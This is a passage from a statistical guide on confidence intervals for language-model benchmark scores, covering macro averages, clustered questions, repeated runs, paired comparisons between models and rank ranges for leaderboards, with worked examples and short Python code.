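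A score interval for the macro average follows Wilson's derivation most closely. For each candidate value, the evaluator finds the category accuracies that average to that value and best fit the data, then uses them to compute the standard error. The interval contains every candidate whose distance from M̂ is at most z times its standard error. This requires a numerical search. In the example, the interval runs from 81.4% to 90.3%. In the simulation with seven high proportions, Escudeiro and colleagues found a coverage of 95.9%, but all of the misses were still on one side.

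| Method | Interval in the five-category example | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Plain (Wald) | 81.5% to 90.9% | 9.4 points |
| Wilson half-widths around M̂ | 81.6% to 90.8% | 9.2 points |
| Averaged Wilson limits | 75.1% to 92.1% | 17.0 points |
| Square-and-add | 80.5% to 90.1% | 9.5 points |
| Stratified Wilson, z′ = 1.25 | 79.8% to 90.3% | 10.4 points |
| One Wilson interval with n* = 208 | 80.9% to 90.2% | 9.4 points |
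| Shared extra answers | 80.9% to 90.3% | 9.5 points |
| Score | 81.4% to 90.3% | 8.9 points |

Apart from the averaged limits, the methods differ by less than 2 points at the lower end and 1 point at the upper end, so one example with five categories is a poor way to choose between them.

For Bayesian intervals, the corresponding solution is a hierarchical model, which treats the category accuracies as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the data. If 57 categories all score around 90%, the estimated distribution is centered near 90%, so the model pulls each category's estimate towards 90% instead of 50%. When the categories are the same size, pulling them towards their own mean leaves the average almost unchanged.

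When categories differ in size, a hierarchical model can still shift the macro average, because it pulls the estimates for small categories more strongly toward the centre of the fitted distribution. Suppose that in the five-category example this distribution is centred on 86.2% and carries as much weight as 20 questions per category. Category E's estimate then rises from 60% to 73%, and the macro average rises to 87.0%. This is reasonable if E is an ordinary category whose score was low by chance, but if E tests something the model can't do, the shift hides the weakness that a macro average is supposed to reveal.

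### When every category is perfect

If a model answers every question correctly, the plain interval has no width, and the formulas for z′ and n* both become 0/0. The cicalc function stops with an error.

One fallback, which Liu and Kott adopt from earlier work on surveys, is to set n* to the actual number of questions. For the example's 595 questions, the Wilson lower limit would be 99.4%. That limit is much too high for a macro average with a small category. A model with a true accuracy of 85% in category E and 100% elsewhere has a macro average of 97.0%, and it gets all 595 questions right 3.9% of the time (0.85²⁰ = 0.039).

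Liu and Kott also suggest a cap on the lower limit that depends on the most thinly sampled stratum. For a macro average and a 95% interval, it becomes

0.025^( 1 / (J × n_min) )

where n_min is the size of the smallest category. In the example, J × n_min is 5 × 20 = 100 and the cap is 96.4%. After a perfect result, this cap can itself be the lower limit. The probability of a perfect result is at most the product of the category accuracies raised to the power n_min, and the mean of several accuracies is never less than their geometric mean. So any set of true accuracies with at least a 2.5% chance of a perfect result has a macro average of at least 96.4%.

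The square-and-add interval also works after a perfect result, though its lower limit of 95.5% is a little more cautious than necessary. Using Wilson half-widths around the score gives a lower limit of 97.8%, which is too high because it excludes the 97.0% model above.

Perfect scores in only some categories can also cause problems. Suppose the model gets 12 out of 20 in category E and everything right elsewhere. Only category E then has a nonzero standard error, so the ratio in the formula for z′ is 1 and z′ equals z. The stratified Wilson interval becomes the average of the categories' full 95% limits, from 82.7% to 95.6%. Square-and-add gives 86.7% to 95.6%. Tang notes that the standard errors in the formula can also come from the category confidence intervals. Using h_c / z in place of s_c reduces z′ to 1.29 and narrows the interval to 86.8% to 94.6%.

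The effective sample size method is less reliable when the smallest category has a perfect score. If E's score were 20 out of 20 and the other four categories were unchanged, the macro average would be 94.2%, with an interval of 92.0% to 95.8%, and n* would be 602, more than the total number of questions. But a model with a true accuracy of 86% in E would get 20 out of 20 about 5% of the time, and its true macro average could easily be near 91.4%, below this interval. The square-and-add lower limit of 89.3% is more believable in this case.

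### Categories with one to five questions

Wilson intervals are extremely wide for very small categories. One right answer to one question gives an interval from 20.7% to 100%, and three out of three gives one from 43.9% to 100%. These intervals are sensible for a single category, but combining many of them produces a badly lopsided macro interval.

With 50 categories of three questions, each with a true accuracy of 90%, most categories have a perfect score. Each perfect score contributes 56 points to the lower side of the square-and-add calculation and nothing to the upper side. The upper limit therefore falls below the true value about 17% of the time, and coverage is only about 83%. A Wilson interval on all 150 questions has 96.0% coverage, and it is valid for the macro average here because equal category sizes make the macro and micro averages the same.

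When category sizes differ, the effective sample size is the best general choice. However, the variance formula should divide by n_c − 1 instead of n_c, because dividing by n_c produces a large bias in categories this small.

This correction is impossible for a category with a single question. One solution is to merge it with a related category before looking at the scores, which changes what the macro average measures. Another is to assume that every category has a variance of M̂ (1 − M̂) / n_c. The effective sample size is then J² / Σ (1/n_c). The assumption is slightly cautious for categories of equal size, but it can be too optimistic if the model's accuracy is closest to 50% in the smallest categories.

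No formula fully corrects for very unequal category sizes. Liu and Kott simulated three equally weighted strata with 10, 10 and 30 observations and true proportions of about 89%, 94% and nearly 100%. They computed one-sided 95% lower limits by using an effective sample size in the Clopper–Pearson formula, the most conservative method they tested, and coverage was only 87.8%. They advise against sampling rates that vary widely between strata, and a benchmark designer who plans to report a macro average should likewise avoid tiny categories.

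### Choosing a procedure

| Data | Interval for the macro average |
|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers in every category, at least 6 questions in each | Stratified Wilson, or one Wilson interval with n* |
| A few categories, with a perfect score in one of the smallest | Square-and-add |
| Many categories, some or most of them perfect | One Wilson interval with n*, using n_c − 1 in the variance |
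| Every answer right | 0.025^(1 / (J × n_min)) to 100% |
| Many categories with 2 to 5 questions | One Wilson interval with n*, using n_c − 1 in the variance |
| Some categories with a single question | Merge them in advance, or use n* = J² / Σ (1/n_c) |
| Bayesian analysis with many categories | Hierarchical model, not independent uniform priors |

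## Correlated questions and repeated runs

Wilson's derivation uses √( p (1 − p) / n ) as the standard deviation of the score, which is correct only if the n answers are independent. Many benchmarks include several questions about one text, translations of one problem into several languages, or several answers to the same question. The score then varies more from sample to sample than this formula predicts. This makes the Wilson interval too narrow, just like the Wald interval, because Wilson's correction only addresses scores near 0% and 100%.

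Suppose a reading test has 20 passages with five questions each, and a model either understands a passage and answers all five correctly or gets all five wrong. If it scores 85 out of 100, the Wilson interval is 76.7% to 90.7%. But the test has only 20 independent results, and the interval for 17 successes out of 20 is 64.0% to 94.8%.

### The design effect

Clusters are usually less extreme than this. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within a cluster are:

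ρ = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

It is also the correlation between the results on two questions from the same cluster. It is 0 if the questions are independent and 1 if the answers in each cluster are either all correct or all wrong.

To see its effect on the score, take clusters of m questions each. The variance of the number of right answers is the sum of the questions' own variances, p (1 − p) each, plus a covariance of ρ p (1 − p) for every ordered pair within a cluster. Each question has m − 1 partners, so dividing by n² gives

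Var(p̂) = p (1 − p) / n × [ 1 + (m − 1) ρ ]

The factor in brackets is the design effect. The effective sample size is n divided by the design effect, and the interval widens by a factor of roughly its square root.

When clusters differ in size, the derivation gives Σ m_g² / n in place of m, where m_g is the size of cluster g. A common approximation uses the mean cluster size instead, which can be much smaller. With nine passages of 5 questions and one of 55, Σ m_g² / n is 32.5, but the mean is 10.

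The effective sample size replaces n in the Wilson formula, and p̂ times the effective size replaces k. For the reading test with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 and the effective size is 100 / 2.2 = 45.5. Because a small number of clusters gives an unreliable variance estimate, Anglin recommends reducing the effective size further by multiplying it by (z / t)², where t is the quantile of Student's t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. For 20 passages, t is 2.093 and the effective size falls to 39.9.

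| Assumption about the 100 questions | Size in the formula | Wilson interval for 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 76.7% to 90.7% |
| ρ = 0.3 | 45.5 | 71.9% to 92.6% |
| ρ = 0.3, adjusted for 20 clusters | 39.9 | 70.9% to 92.9% |
| ρ = 1 | 20 | 64.0% to 94.8% |

Unlike SciPy, the `wilson` function in the earlier code accepts fractional counts.

Anglin tested these adjustments on simulated texts by 5 to 50 people, with about 30 texts per person, a true accuracy of 90% and ρ near 0.1. Unadjusted Agresti–Coull intervals covered the true value only about 65% of the time. With 20 people, using the effective size raised coverage to 93.0%, and also adjusting for the number of people raised it to 94.7%. Fully adjusted Wilson intervals were also approximately accurate.

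### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator who has the question-level results can compute the standard error without estimating ρ. For each cluster g, take the number of right answers k_g and subtract the number expected at the overall accuracy, m_g p̂. Then

SE = (1/n) √( Σ (k_g − m_g p̂)² )

This formula is a shorter way to write the clustered standard error that Miller recommends. In the all-or-nothing reading test, 17 passages have a difference of 5 − 4.25 = 0.75 and three have a difference of −4.25. The standard error is 8.0 points, the same as for 17 out of 20. The effective sample size is p̂ (1 − p̂) / SE², which is again 20.

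For a macro average, the evaluator computes this standard error within each category and combines the results as before:

SE(M̂) = √( Σ w_c² SE_c² )

Suppose that in the five-category example, category A's 400 questions come from 40 passages and category E's 20 questions come from four, with ρ = 0.2 in both. The design effects are 2.8 for A and 1.8 for E. The macro standard error rises from 2.39 to 3.12 points, and the Wilson interval with n* widens from 80.9%–90.2% to 79.0%–91.2%. Almost all of the increase comes from E, since clustering in A alone would raise the standard error only to 2.42 points.

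### Measured design effects

Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes each math problem translated into several languages. The last column gives the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE / naive SE | Effective questions |
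|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

RACE-H therefore provides more information than DROP, even though it has only slightly more than a third as many questions. Based on this evidence, Miller thinks the reading-comprehension intervals published for the Llama 3 models are probably too narrow.

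*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of drawing the same number of questions from fewer sources. GSM-Symbolic generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. For one small model, ρ within templates was about 0.74. The standard deviation of a 100-problem score rose from 2.7 points with 100 templates to 9.2 points with 10. Ordinary intervals kept almost the same width, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

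On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, the median ρ was only 0.034. A small correlation still matters if the clusters are large. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories, rather than at random, raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

A sample with very few clusters has too little information about the variation between them. Qiu resampled whole clusters, a method called the cluster bootstrap, and got 85% coverage with 10 templates, 53% with two repositories and 0% with one. In simulations, Bowyer and colleagues also found clustered standard errors inadequate on small tests. Qiu got much better coverage by estimating ρ from other data and widening ordinary intervals by the square root of the resulting design effect. Coverage was then 93% to 98% on the GSM-Symbolic samples with few templates and 94% to 95% on the SWE-bench samples.

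As few as three earlier submissions were enough to plan a typical SWE-bench evaluation, while GSM-Symbolic needed results from at least 15 original problems. But ρ also depends on the model, and mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across SWE-bench submissions. The correction also failed for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, with coverage as low as 76%.

### Clusters or fixed categories

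Whether a high ρ calls for a wider interval depends on whether the groups are chosen at random. Qiu grouped the MATH-500 problems by subject and difficulty level and found a ρ of 0.40. When each sample used a different random selection of these groups, ordinary intervals covered the true score 58% of the time, and the design-effect correction raised this to 95%. But when every sample had the same mix of subjects and levels, ordinary intervals already had 99% coverage, so they needed no correction.

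*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the 14 subjects of the MMLU-Pro benchmark as clusters of about 859 questions. For differences between models with neighbouring ranks, the median design effect was 1.88, but one pair had a design effect of 31.5, even though ρ was only 0.036. A score defined over these 14 subjects does not need to be adjusted for this design effect.

In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) tested four models on strategic games, with 20 trials per model in each combination of game, opponent and condition. Cluster-bootstrap intervals for the four models were a median 4.1 times wider than Wilson intervals. With 20 trials per combination, this ratio can hardly exceed √20, or about 4.5, so the repeated trials added very little information about other games. For the estimate pooled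 over all models, the ratio was 7.6. Their figures show the wider intervals, which is sensible for conclusions about strategic reasoning in general.

Clustering also matters less if an evaluator draws individual questions at random from a fixed list and wants to estimate the score on that whole list. In Anglin's simulations of such sampling, unadjusted intervals had about 95% coverage even though the texts came from the same people.

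### Several answers to the same question

Evaluators often run small benchmarks several times. According to *When LLMs get significantly worse*, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index ran the 30 problems of AIME 2025 ten times as of fall 2025. Suppose a model solves the same 27 problems in every run. Pooling the runs gives 270 correct answers out of 300, with a Wilson interval of 86.1% to 92.9%. But the nine repeat runs added no information about how the model would do on other problems, so the appropriate interval is the one for 27 out of 30, which is 74.4% to 96.5%.

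In general, K answers to one question form a cluster of size K. If q is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, ρ is the variance of q divided by p (1 − p). The correct procedure is to average the K results for each question first, then compute the standard error from the N question averages. Its square estimates

( variance of q + mean of q (1 − q) / K ) / N

Extra runs reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, where q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two terms are 1/12 and 1/(6K). With 100 questions, the standard error is 5.0 points for one run, 4.1 for two, 3.5 for four and 3.2 for ten, and it never falls below 2.9. The effective sample size for ten runs is 0.25 / 0.0316² = 250, which can be used in the Wilson formula instead of the 1,000 that pooling would use.

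For accuracy on these exact questions, the standard error with ten runs is 1.3 points. The pooled standard error is 1.6 points, which is too small for new questions and too large for the fixed set. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou (2026) found the same pattern in 15,840 runs by 16 models on 99 programming problems. Pooled intervals were about half as wide as needed for new problems and twice as wide as needed for the fixed set.

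The most that repetition can reduce the variance for new questions is a factor of

1 + mean of q (1 − q) / variance of q

which equals 1/ρ. It is 3 in Miller's example, but Zhou measured a median of 1.34 and a maximum of 1.71. Even unlimited runs would therefore narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. Zhou also derives the number of runs that gives the most precision for a fixed budget:

√( mean of q (1 − q) / variance of q × cost of a new problem / cost of a run )

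At the median ratio of 0.34, two or three runs per problem are justified if a problem costs 20 times as much as a run. Two or three runs are also enough to estimate the two variance components separately.

Judging the same answer repeatedly also adds limited information. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge each answer ten times. On the balanced part of their data, the correlation ρ among repeated judgments was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

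Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the model's answers less random, is not a good substitute for repetition. Miller considers a true-or-false test with q again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every q becomes 0 or 1 and the variance of q rises from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is no more precise than before, and further runs add no precision. In practice, some randomness may remain at temperature zero, where *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that results still varied between runs.

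### Variation beyond the binomial

In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek tested whether binomial variation between runs could explain results on AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, a benchmark for AI agents. They used a Rasch model, which predicts q from one number for the language model's ability and one for the question's difficulty. Adding a parameter for variation beyond the binomial markedly improved the fit on both benchmarks. The rankings hardly changed (correlation of at least 0.995), but standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

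*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can find known software vulnerabilities, gives a similar result. A statistical model with extra variation predicted the data better than the binomial version, by 155 units of log predictive density (standard error 21).

One possible cause is that a language model is unusually good or bad at a particular question relative to its overall ability, which a Rasch model cannot represent. Averaging by question accounts for this because it uses the observed spread of the question averages. The other possible cause is that something changes between runs and affects many questions at once, such as a different software version on the provider's servers. Averaging by question does not account for this, so the evaluator has to compare whole runs.

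*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Bayesian interval for repeated runs on a fixed set of questions. The method gives every question its own uniform prior, so the pull towards 50% accumulates as it did for macro averages. A model that solves all 30 problems in each of four runs gets an estimate of 83.3% and a 95% interval of about 78% to 88%. Rankings don't change when all models have the same number of runs, because the pull preserves the order of the scores. The plain average is better for reporting a score, and the paper also shows how to rescale the standard deviation for use with it.

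### NIST's comparison of three methods

Keller and colleagues compared three ways to compute intervals, using results from 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The simple average uses the standard deviation of the question results divided by √n. The regression-free method averages several runs per question and uses a standard error suited to the target. The generalized linear mixed model is a regression that estimates the language models' abilities and treats question difficulties as draws from a distribution.

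On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated accuracies were similar, but the interval widths depended on both the method and the target:

| Method | Accuracy on these questions | Accuracy on similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Much too wide | Valid, widest |
| Regression-free | Valid | Valid, narrower |
| Mixed model | Not shown | Narrowest, with more assumptions |

The intervals for the larger population of similar questions were wider than those for the fixed set. NIST notes that some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on that population.

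An evaluator can also use a mixed model to find where more runs would help. The models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and one about logical fallacies. Their answers to the same question were less consistent on the fallacies task, so repeated runs should improve precision more there. Accuracy varied more between questions on the table task, so new questions should help more there. For a single published score, the regression-free method is easier to check and a safer default. The mixed model is more useful to an evaluator who has results from many models and can test its assumptions.

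### Covariance between categories

Computing a clustered standard error within each category misses the correlation between categories when a cluster spans more than one. If MGSM's languages are the categories, for example, each problem occurs only once in each category, so there is no clustering within a category. But a hard problem lowers the score in every language. Treating the languages as independent gives a macro standard error of about 0.86 points, while the correct value in Miller's data is 1.62.

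The solution is to add up each cluster's contributions to the macro average across all categories before squaring them:

```python
# One entry per question: s is 1 or 0; cat and cluster are labels from 0 up
n_c = np.bincount(cat)
p_c = np.bincount(cat, weights=s) / n_c
r = (s - p_c[cat]) / (len(n_c) * n_c[cat])
se = np.sqrt(np.sum(np.bincount(cluster, weights=r)**2))
```

If no cluster crosses a category boundary, this gives the same result as the formula for separate categories.

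A shared prompt template is harder to correct for, because every question belongs to the same cluster. Suppose a benchmark has 57 categories, each with a standard error of 3 points from question sampling, and the choice of template moves all the scores together with a standard deviation of 1 point. Averaging the categories reduces the question error to 3 / √57 = 0.4 points but leaves the template error at 1 point. The total is √(0.4² + 1²) = 1.1 points, almost three times what the usual formula gives. Adding questions or categories would not reduce the template error.

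Answer parsers, the programs that extract and mark a model's answers, can cause the same problem. Zhang and Martinez cite a standard rule-based checker that was right only 66.95% of the time on one set of answers, mainly because it rejected correct formulas written in a different form. If a parser rejects 4% of correct answers in every category, a true macro average of 90% becomes 86.4%. With 57 categories of 100 questions, the interval's half-width is about 0.8 points, so the interval would miss the true value because of the 3.6-point error. A standard error computed from the same marks cannot detect this bias.

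### Checks for each problem

| Possible problem | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Questions share a source | Compute the clustered standard error, then repeat with the cluster labels shuffled within each category | The real value is above nearly all the shuffled ones |
| Sources are unlabelled | Group similar prompts, then do the same check | As above |
| Someone pooled repeated runs | Recompute the half-width with KN in place of N | It matches the published half-width |
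| Runs share a disturbance | Divide the variance of the run scores by Σ q̂ (1 − q̂) / N² × K / (K − 1) | The ratio is well above 1 |
| Categories share a template effect | Run several templates and compare the variance of the macro average with the sum of the category variances divided by J² | The macro variance is much larger |
| The parser makes errors | Mark a random sample of answers by hand in each category | Correct answers marked wrong, or the reverse |

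When sources are unlabelled, Llewellyn and Gray (*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*) group prompts by their embeddings, which are numerical representations that place similar prompts close together. They recovered the clusters consistently on tests of resistance to adversarial prompts. Similar wording does not prove that the results are correlated, so the shuffling check is still necessary.

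The ratio for repeated runs is imprecise when there are only a few runs. With five independent runs, it exceeds 2.4 about 5% of the time by chance, so a ratio of 2 is weak evidence of a shared disturbance.

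## Using intervals to compare and rank models

Many leaderboard readers decide which of two models is better by checking whether their intervals overlap. Hariri and colleagues recommend this check for language models, with the rule "do not declare a winner when intervals overlap". If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level, but it may also be significant when they do overlap.

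### The arithmetic of overlap

Suppose that two models' scores have the same standard error, SE. Each interval extends about 1.96 SE from its score, so the intervals separate only when the gap is larger than 3.92 SE. A proper test compares the gap with the standard error of the difference:

SE_diff = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r SE_A SE_B )

Here r is the correlation between the two models' marks on the same questions. If each model answered an independent set of questions, r is 0, SE_diff is √2 SE, and a gap of 2.77 SE is enough. If both answered the same questions and r is 0.5, SE_diff equals SE and a gap of 1.96 SE is enough, which is half the gap required under the overlap rule. Positive correlations are normal because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

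If two models' intervals don't overlap, the difference between the models is significant, because SE_diff can never be larger than SE_A + SE_B. This is exact for Wald intervals and very nearly true for Wilson intervals. However, requiring that the intervals don't overlap is a very strict test. In 10,000 simulated comparisons of samples with the same mean, *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that the 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time, whereas a 5% test would find no difference 95% of the time.

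Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, noted how often analysts judge a difference by whether two confidence intervals overlap. *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that this check comes closest to a 5% test when the intervals are 84% intervals. Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, keeps the 95% intervals but lets them overlap by half the length of one arm. Both rules assume independent samples. No single level works for models tested on the same questions, because the right level depends on the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be 67%.

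Hariri and colleagues also give a z-score for the difference between two models, which is a better rule than interval overlap. Their formula correctly omits a correlation term because they estimate accuracy on a fixed set of questions, and the randomness of the answers is independent between models. For accuracy over a population of questions, the formula needs that term.

### Two models on the same 1,000 questions

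Suppose model A gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 880. Their results on the individual questions are:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 850 | 50 |
| A wrong | 30 | 70 |

The Wilson intervals are 88.0% to 91.7% for A and 85.8% to 89.9% for B, so they overlap. An unpaired test gives a standard error of 1.40 points for the difference, a z of 1.43 and a p-value of 0.15.

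McNemar's test uses only the 80 questions on which the models disagree. The other 920 contain no information about which model is better. If the models were equally accurate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. With b questions that only A gets right and c that only B gets right,

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 20 / √80 = 2.24

and p is 0.025. This is a score test, like the one behind Wilson's interval, and the two are directly related. The 95% Wilson interval for 50 successes out of 80 runs from 51.5% to 72.3%, and McNemar's test rejects equal accuracy exactly when this interval excludes 50%.

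To compute an interval for the difference between A and B, we subtract B's mark from A's on each question, which gives 1, 0 or −1. The mean of these differences is 2.0 points. Their variance is (b + c)/n − 0.02² = 0.0796, so the standard error is √(0.0796 / 1000) = 0.89 points and the interval runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points. The unpaired interval runs from −0.7 to 4.7 points.

The two accuracies alone do not determine the result. All of these cases have scores of 900 and 880:

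| Only A right | Only B right | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 4.47 | below 0.0001 |
| 50 | 30 | 2.24 | 0.025 |
| 110 | 90 | 1.41 | 0.16 |

A reader with only the published scores can't tell these cases apart, so Miller asks evaluators to publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations between models. With the two models' standard errors and their correlation (about 0.6 in the example), a reader can compute SE_diff from the formula above.

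### Paired tests with few questions

The exact version of McNemar's test, which computes the p-value from the binomial distribution, gives 0.033 in the example. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version finds a difference that does not exist, in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% significance level, the exact test's false positive rate averaged only 2.0%, so it misses many real differences. The ordinary version averaged 4.3% and never exceeded 5.4%.

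They recommend the mid-p version as a compromise. It subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, which gives 0.026 here. Its error rate averaged 3.5% and stayed below 5% in every scenario. In Python, for b different from c:

```python
from scipy.stats import binom

b, c = 50, 30
exact = 2 * binom.cdf(min(b, c), b + c, 0.5)
mid_p = exact - binom.pmf(b, b + c, 0.5)
print(exact, mid_p)  # about 0.033 and 0.026
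```

Like the Wald interval, the interval for the difference can have zero width, for example if two models agree on all 20 questions of a test. A score interval for paired results, usually called Tango's interval, avoids this. As in Wilson's derivation, it keeps every candidate difference that a score test would not reject. For a positive candidate δ and no disagreements, the best-fitting model has a probability δ that only A is right and zero that only B is. The variance of the difference is then δ(1 − δ)/n, and solving for the limit gives

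δ = z² / (n + z²)

This equals Wilson's upper limit for a score of zero. With 20 questions, the interval runs from −16.1 to 16.1 points. The Bonett–Price interval, which did well in Arawjo's simulations, runs from −12.6 to 12.6 points.

### The paired difference between macro averages

For a macro average, the evaluator computes the differences question by question and then combines the categories:

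1. For each question, subtract B's mark from A's.
2. In each category, compute the mean difference D_c and the variance v_c of the differences, dividing by n_c − 1.
3. The macro difference is Σ w_c D_c, and its standard error is √( Σ w_c² v_c / n_c ).

The following table compares the model from the five-category example with a second made-up model.

| Category | Questions | A right | B right | Only A right | Only B right | Difference |
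|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 360 | 352 | 24 | 16 | 2 points |
| B | 100 | 85 | 81 | 9 | 5 | 4 points |
| C | 50 | 48 | 46 | 3 | 1 | 4 points |
| D | 25 | 25 | 24 | 1 | 0 | 4 points |
| E | 20 | 12 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 10 points |

The macro averages are 86.2% and 81.4%, a difference of 4.8 points. The paired standard error is 2.84 points, so the interval runs from −0.8 to 10.4. The unpaired standard error would be 3.63 points, with an interval from −2.3 to 11.9.

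The micro averages differ by only 2.9 points, but this smaller gap is statistically significant. Over all 595 questions, the disagreements split 41 to 24, and McNemar's test gives p = 0.035. The macro difference is less certain because category E, which has only 20 questions, contributes 76% of its variance. An evaluator has to choose between the averages before seeing the test results, since otherwise it is easy to pick whichever one shows a significant difference.

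The code is short:

```python
# s_a and s_b are 1 or 0 for each question; cat has category labels from 0 up
d = s_a - s_b
n_c = np.bincount(cat)
D_c = np.bincount(cat, weights=d) / n_c
v_c = np.bincount(cat, weights=(d - D_c[cat])**2) / (n_c - 1)
diff = np.mean(D_c)
se = np.sqrt(np.sum(v_c / n_c)) / len(n_c)
```

If questions share a source, the earlier code for clusters that cross categories also works for differences, with `d` in place of `s`. The design effect of a difference can be smaller than that of a score, because a passage that is hard for both models lowers both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes part of that shared effect.

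A category in which the models never disagree adds nothing to the estimated variance. This hardly matters when there are many categories, but when there are only a few small ones, the evaluator can compute Tango's interval for each category and combine the distances from the estimates to their interval limits by the square-and-add method.

### From one pair to a whole leaderboard

A leaderboard of 30 models has 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. If all 30 models were equally accurate, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 22 false differences on average.

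Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false difference to 5%, regardless of how the tests are correlated. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and only the pairs before it count as different. With 435 pairs, the smallest p-value must be below 0.000115, which corresponds to a z of 3.86. The difference between 900 and 880 right answers has a z of 2.24, well below that threshold.

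In *evalci*, a paper on a Python library for such tests, Chandrahas (2026) compared nine models using their published scores on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and each had an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

This result is weaker evidence of ties than it looks. When recomputed from the published scores, the three gaps have unpaired z values between 2.1 and 2.4, so each would be significant if tested alone. Chandrahas used unpaired tests because the question-level results are not public, and acknowledges that paired tests could only find fewer ties. A correlation of 0.3 between the models' marks would make all three gaps significant after the correction.

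### Reading a rank range

The pairwise results translate directly into a range of possible ranks for each model. If M models compete and rank 1 is the best, then

best possible rank = 1 + number of models shown to be better

worst possible rank = M − number of models shown to be worse

*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) explains the method with five US areas ranked by children's chances of moving up the income scale. Trenton ranks third. The interval for its difference from Linton is entirely below zero, the interval for its difference from Albany is entirely above zero, and the intervals for the other two differences include zero. Linton is therefore better than Trenton and Albany is worse, so Trenton's rank is between 2 and 4.

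These ranges are valid only if the intervals for the differences have simultaneous coverage, meaning that all of them contain their true values at once in 95% of samples. *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making* (2026) gives a resampling method for computing such intervals. On a benchmark, the evaluator would resample questions, keeping all the models' marks on a question together. For each resample, the evaluator measures how far each pair's difference is from the observed one, in standard errors, and records the largest deviation over all pairs. If c is the 95th percentile of these maxima, each interval is the observed difference plus or minus c standard errors. The R package *csranks* computes Mogstad and colleagues' rank sets, according to its RDocumentation page.

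How many pairs to include depends on the question. A developer who wants the rank of one model, chosen in advance, needs only its 29 differences from the others. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the resulting confidence set for that rank a marginal set, and a set that covers all the models' ranks together a simultaneous set. Marginal sets are usually narrower, but they are not valid for a model chosen because it came first.

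A simpler method is to resample the questions, rank the models each time and report the middle 95% of each model's ranks. This fails when models' true scores are tied, because one model will be ahead by chance in the original data and that lead carries over to the resamples. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) reports simulations with ties in which these bootstrap intervals covered the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals from pairwise tests with Holm's correction.

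Rank ranges also depend on what the evaluator treats as random. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) ranks 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 versions of the prompt. When every combination of question and prompt was treated as a separate observation, the models were clearly distinguishable. When the subjects were treated as a sample from a larger population, the ranges widened, and three models could rank fourth. As with intervals for scores, the ranges from the first analysis are too narrow for new questions, and those from the second are too wide for a macro average over these 57 subjects.

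On a very large test, even tiny gaps become statistically significant. The same paper suggests choosing an indifference margin, such as 2 points, and testing whether one model leads by more than that. The evaluator should set the margin in advance. In the 1,000-question example, the interval from 0.3 to 3.7 points shows that A is better, but not that it leads by more than 2 points.

All of these methods assume one analysis at a planned sample size. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. Standard rank sets with a nominal 5% error rate were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs. The paper's alternative stays valid however often the results are checked, and evaluators can stop testing a model once it is clear whether that model belongs in, say, the top three. The method requires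 the questions to come in random order.

### The top score is probably too high

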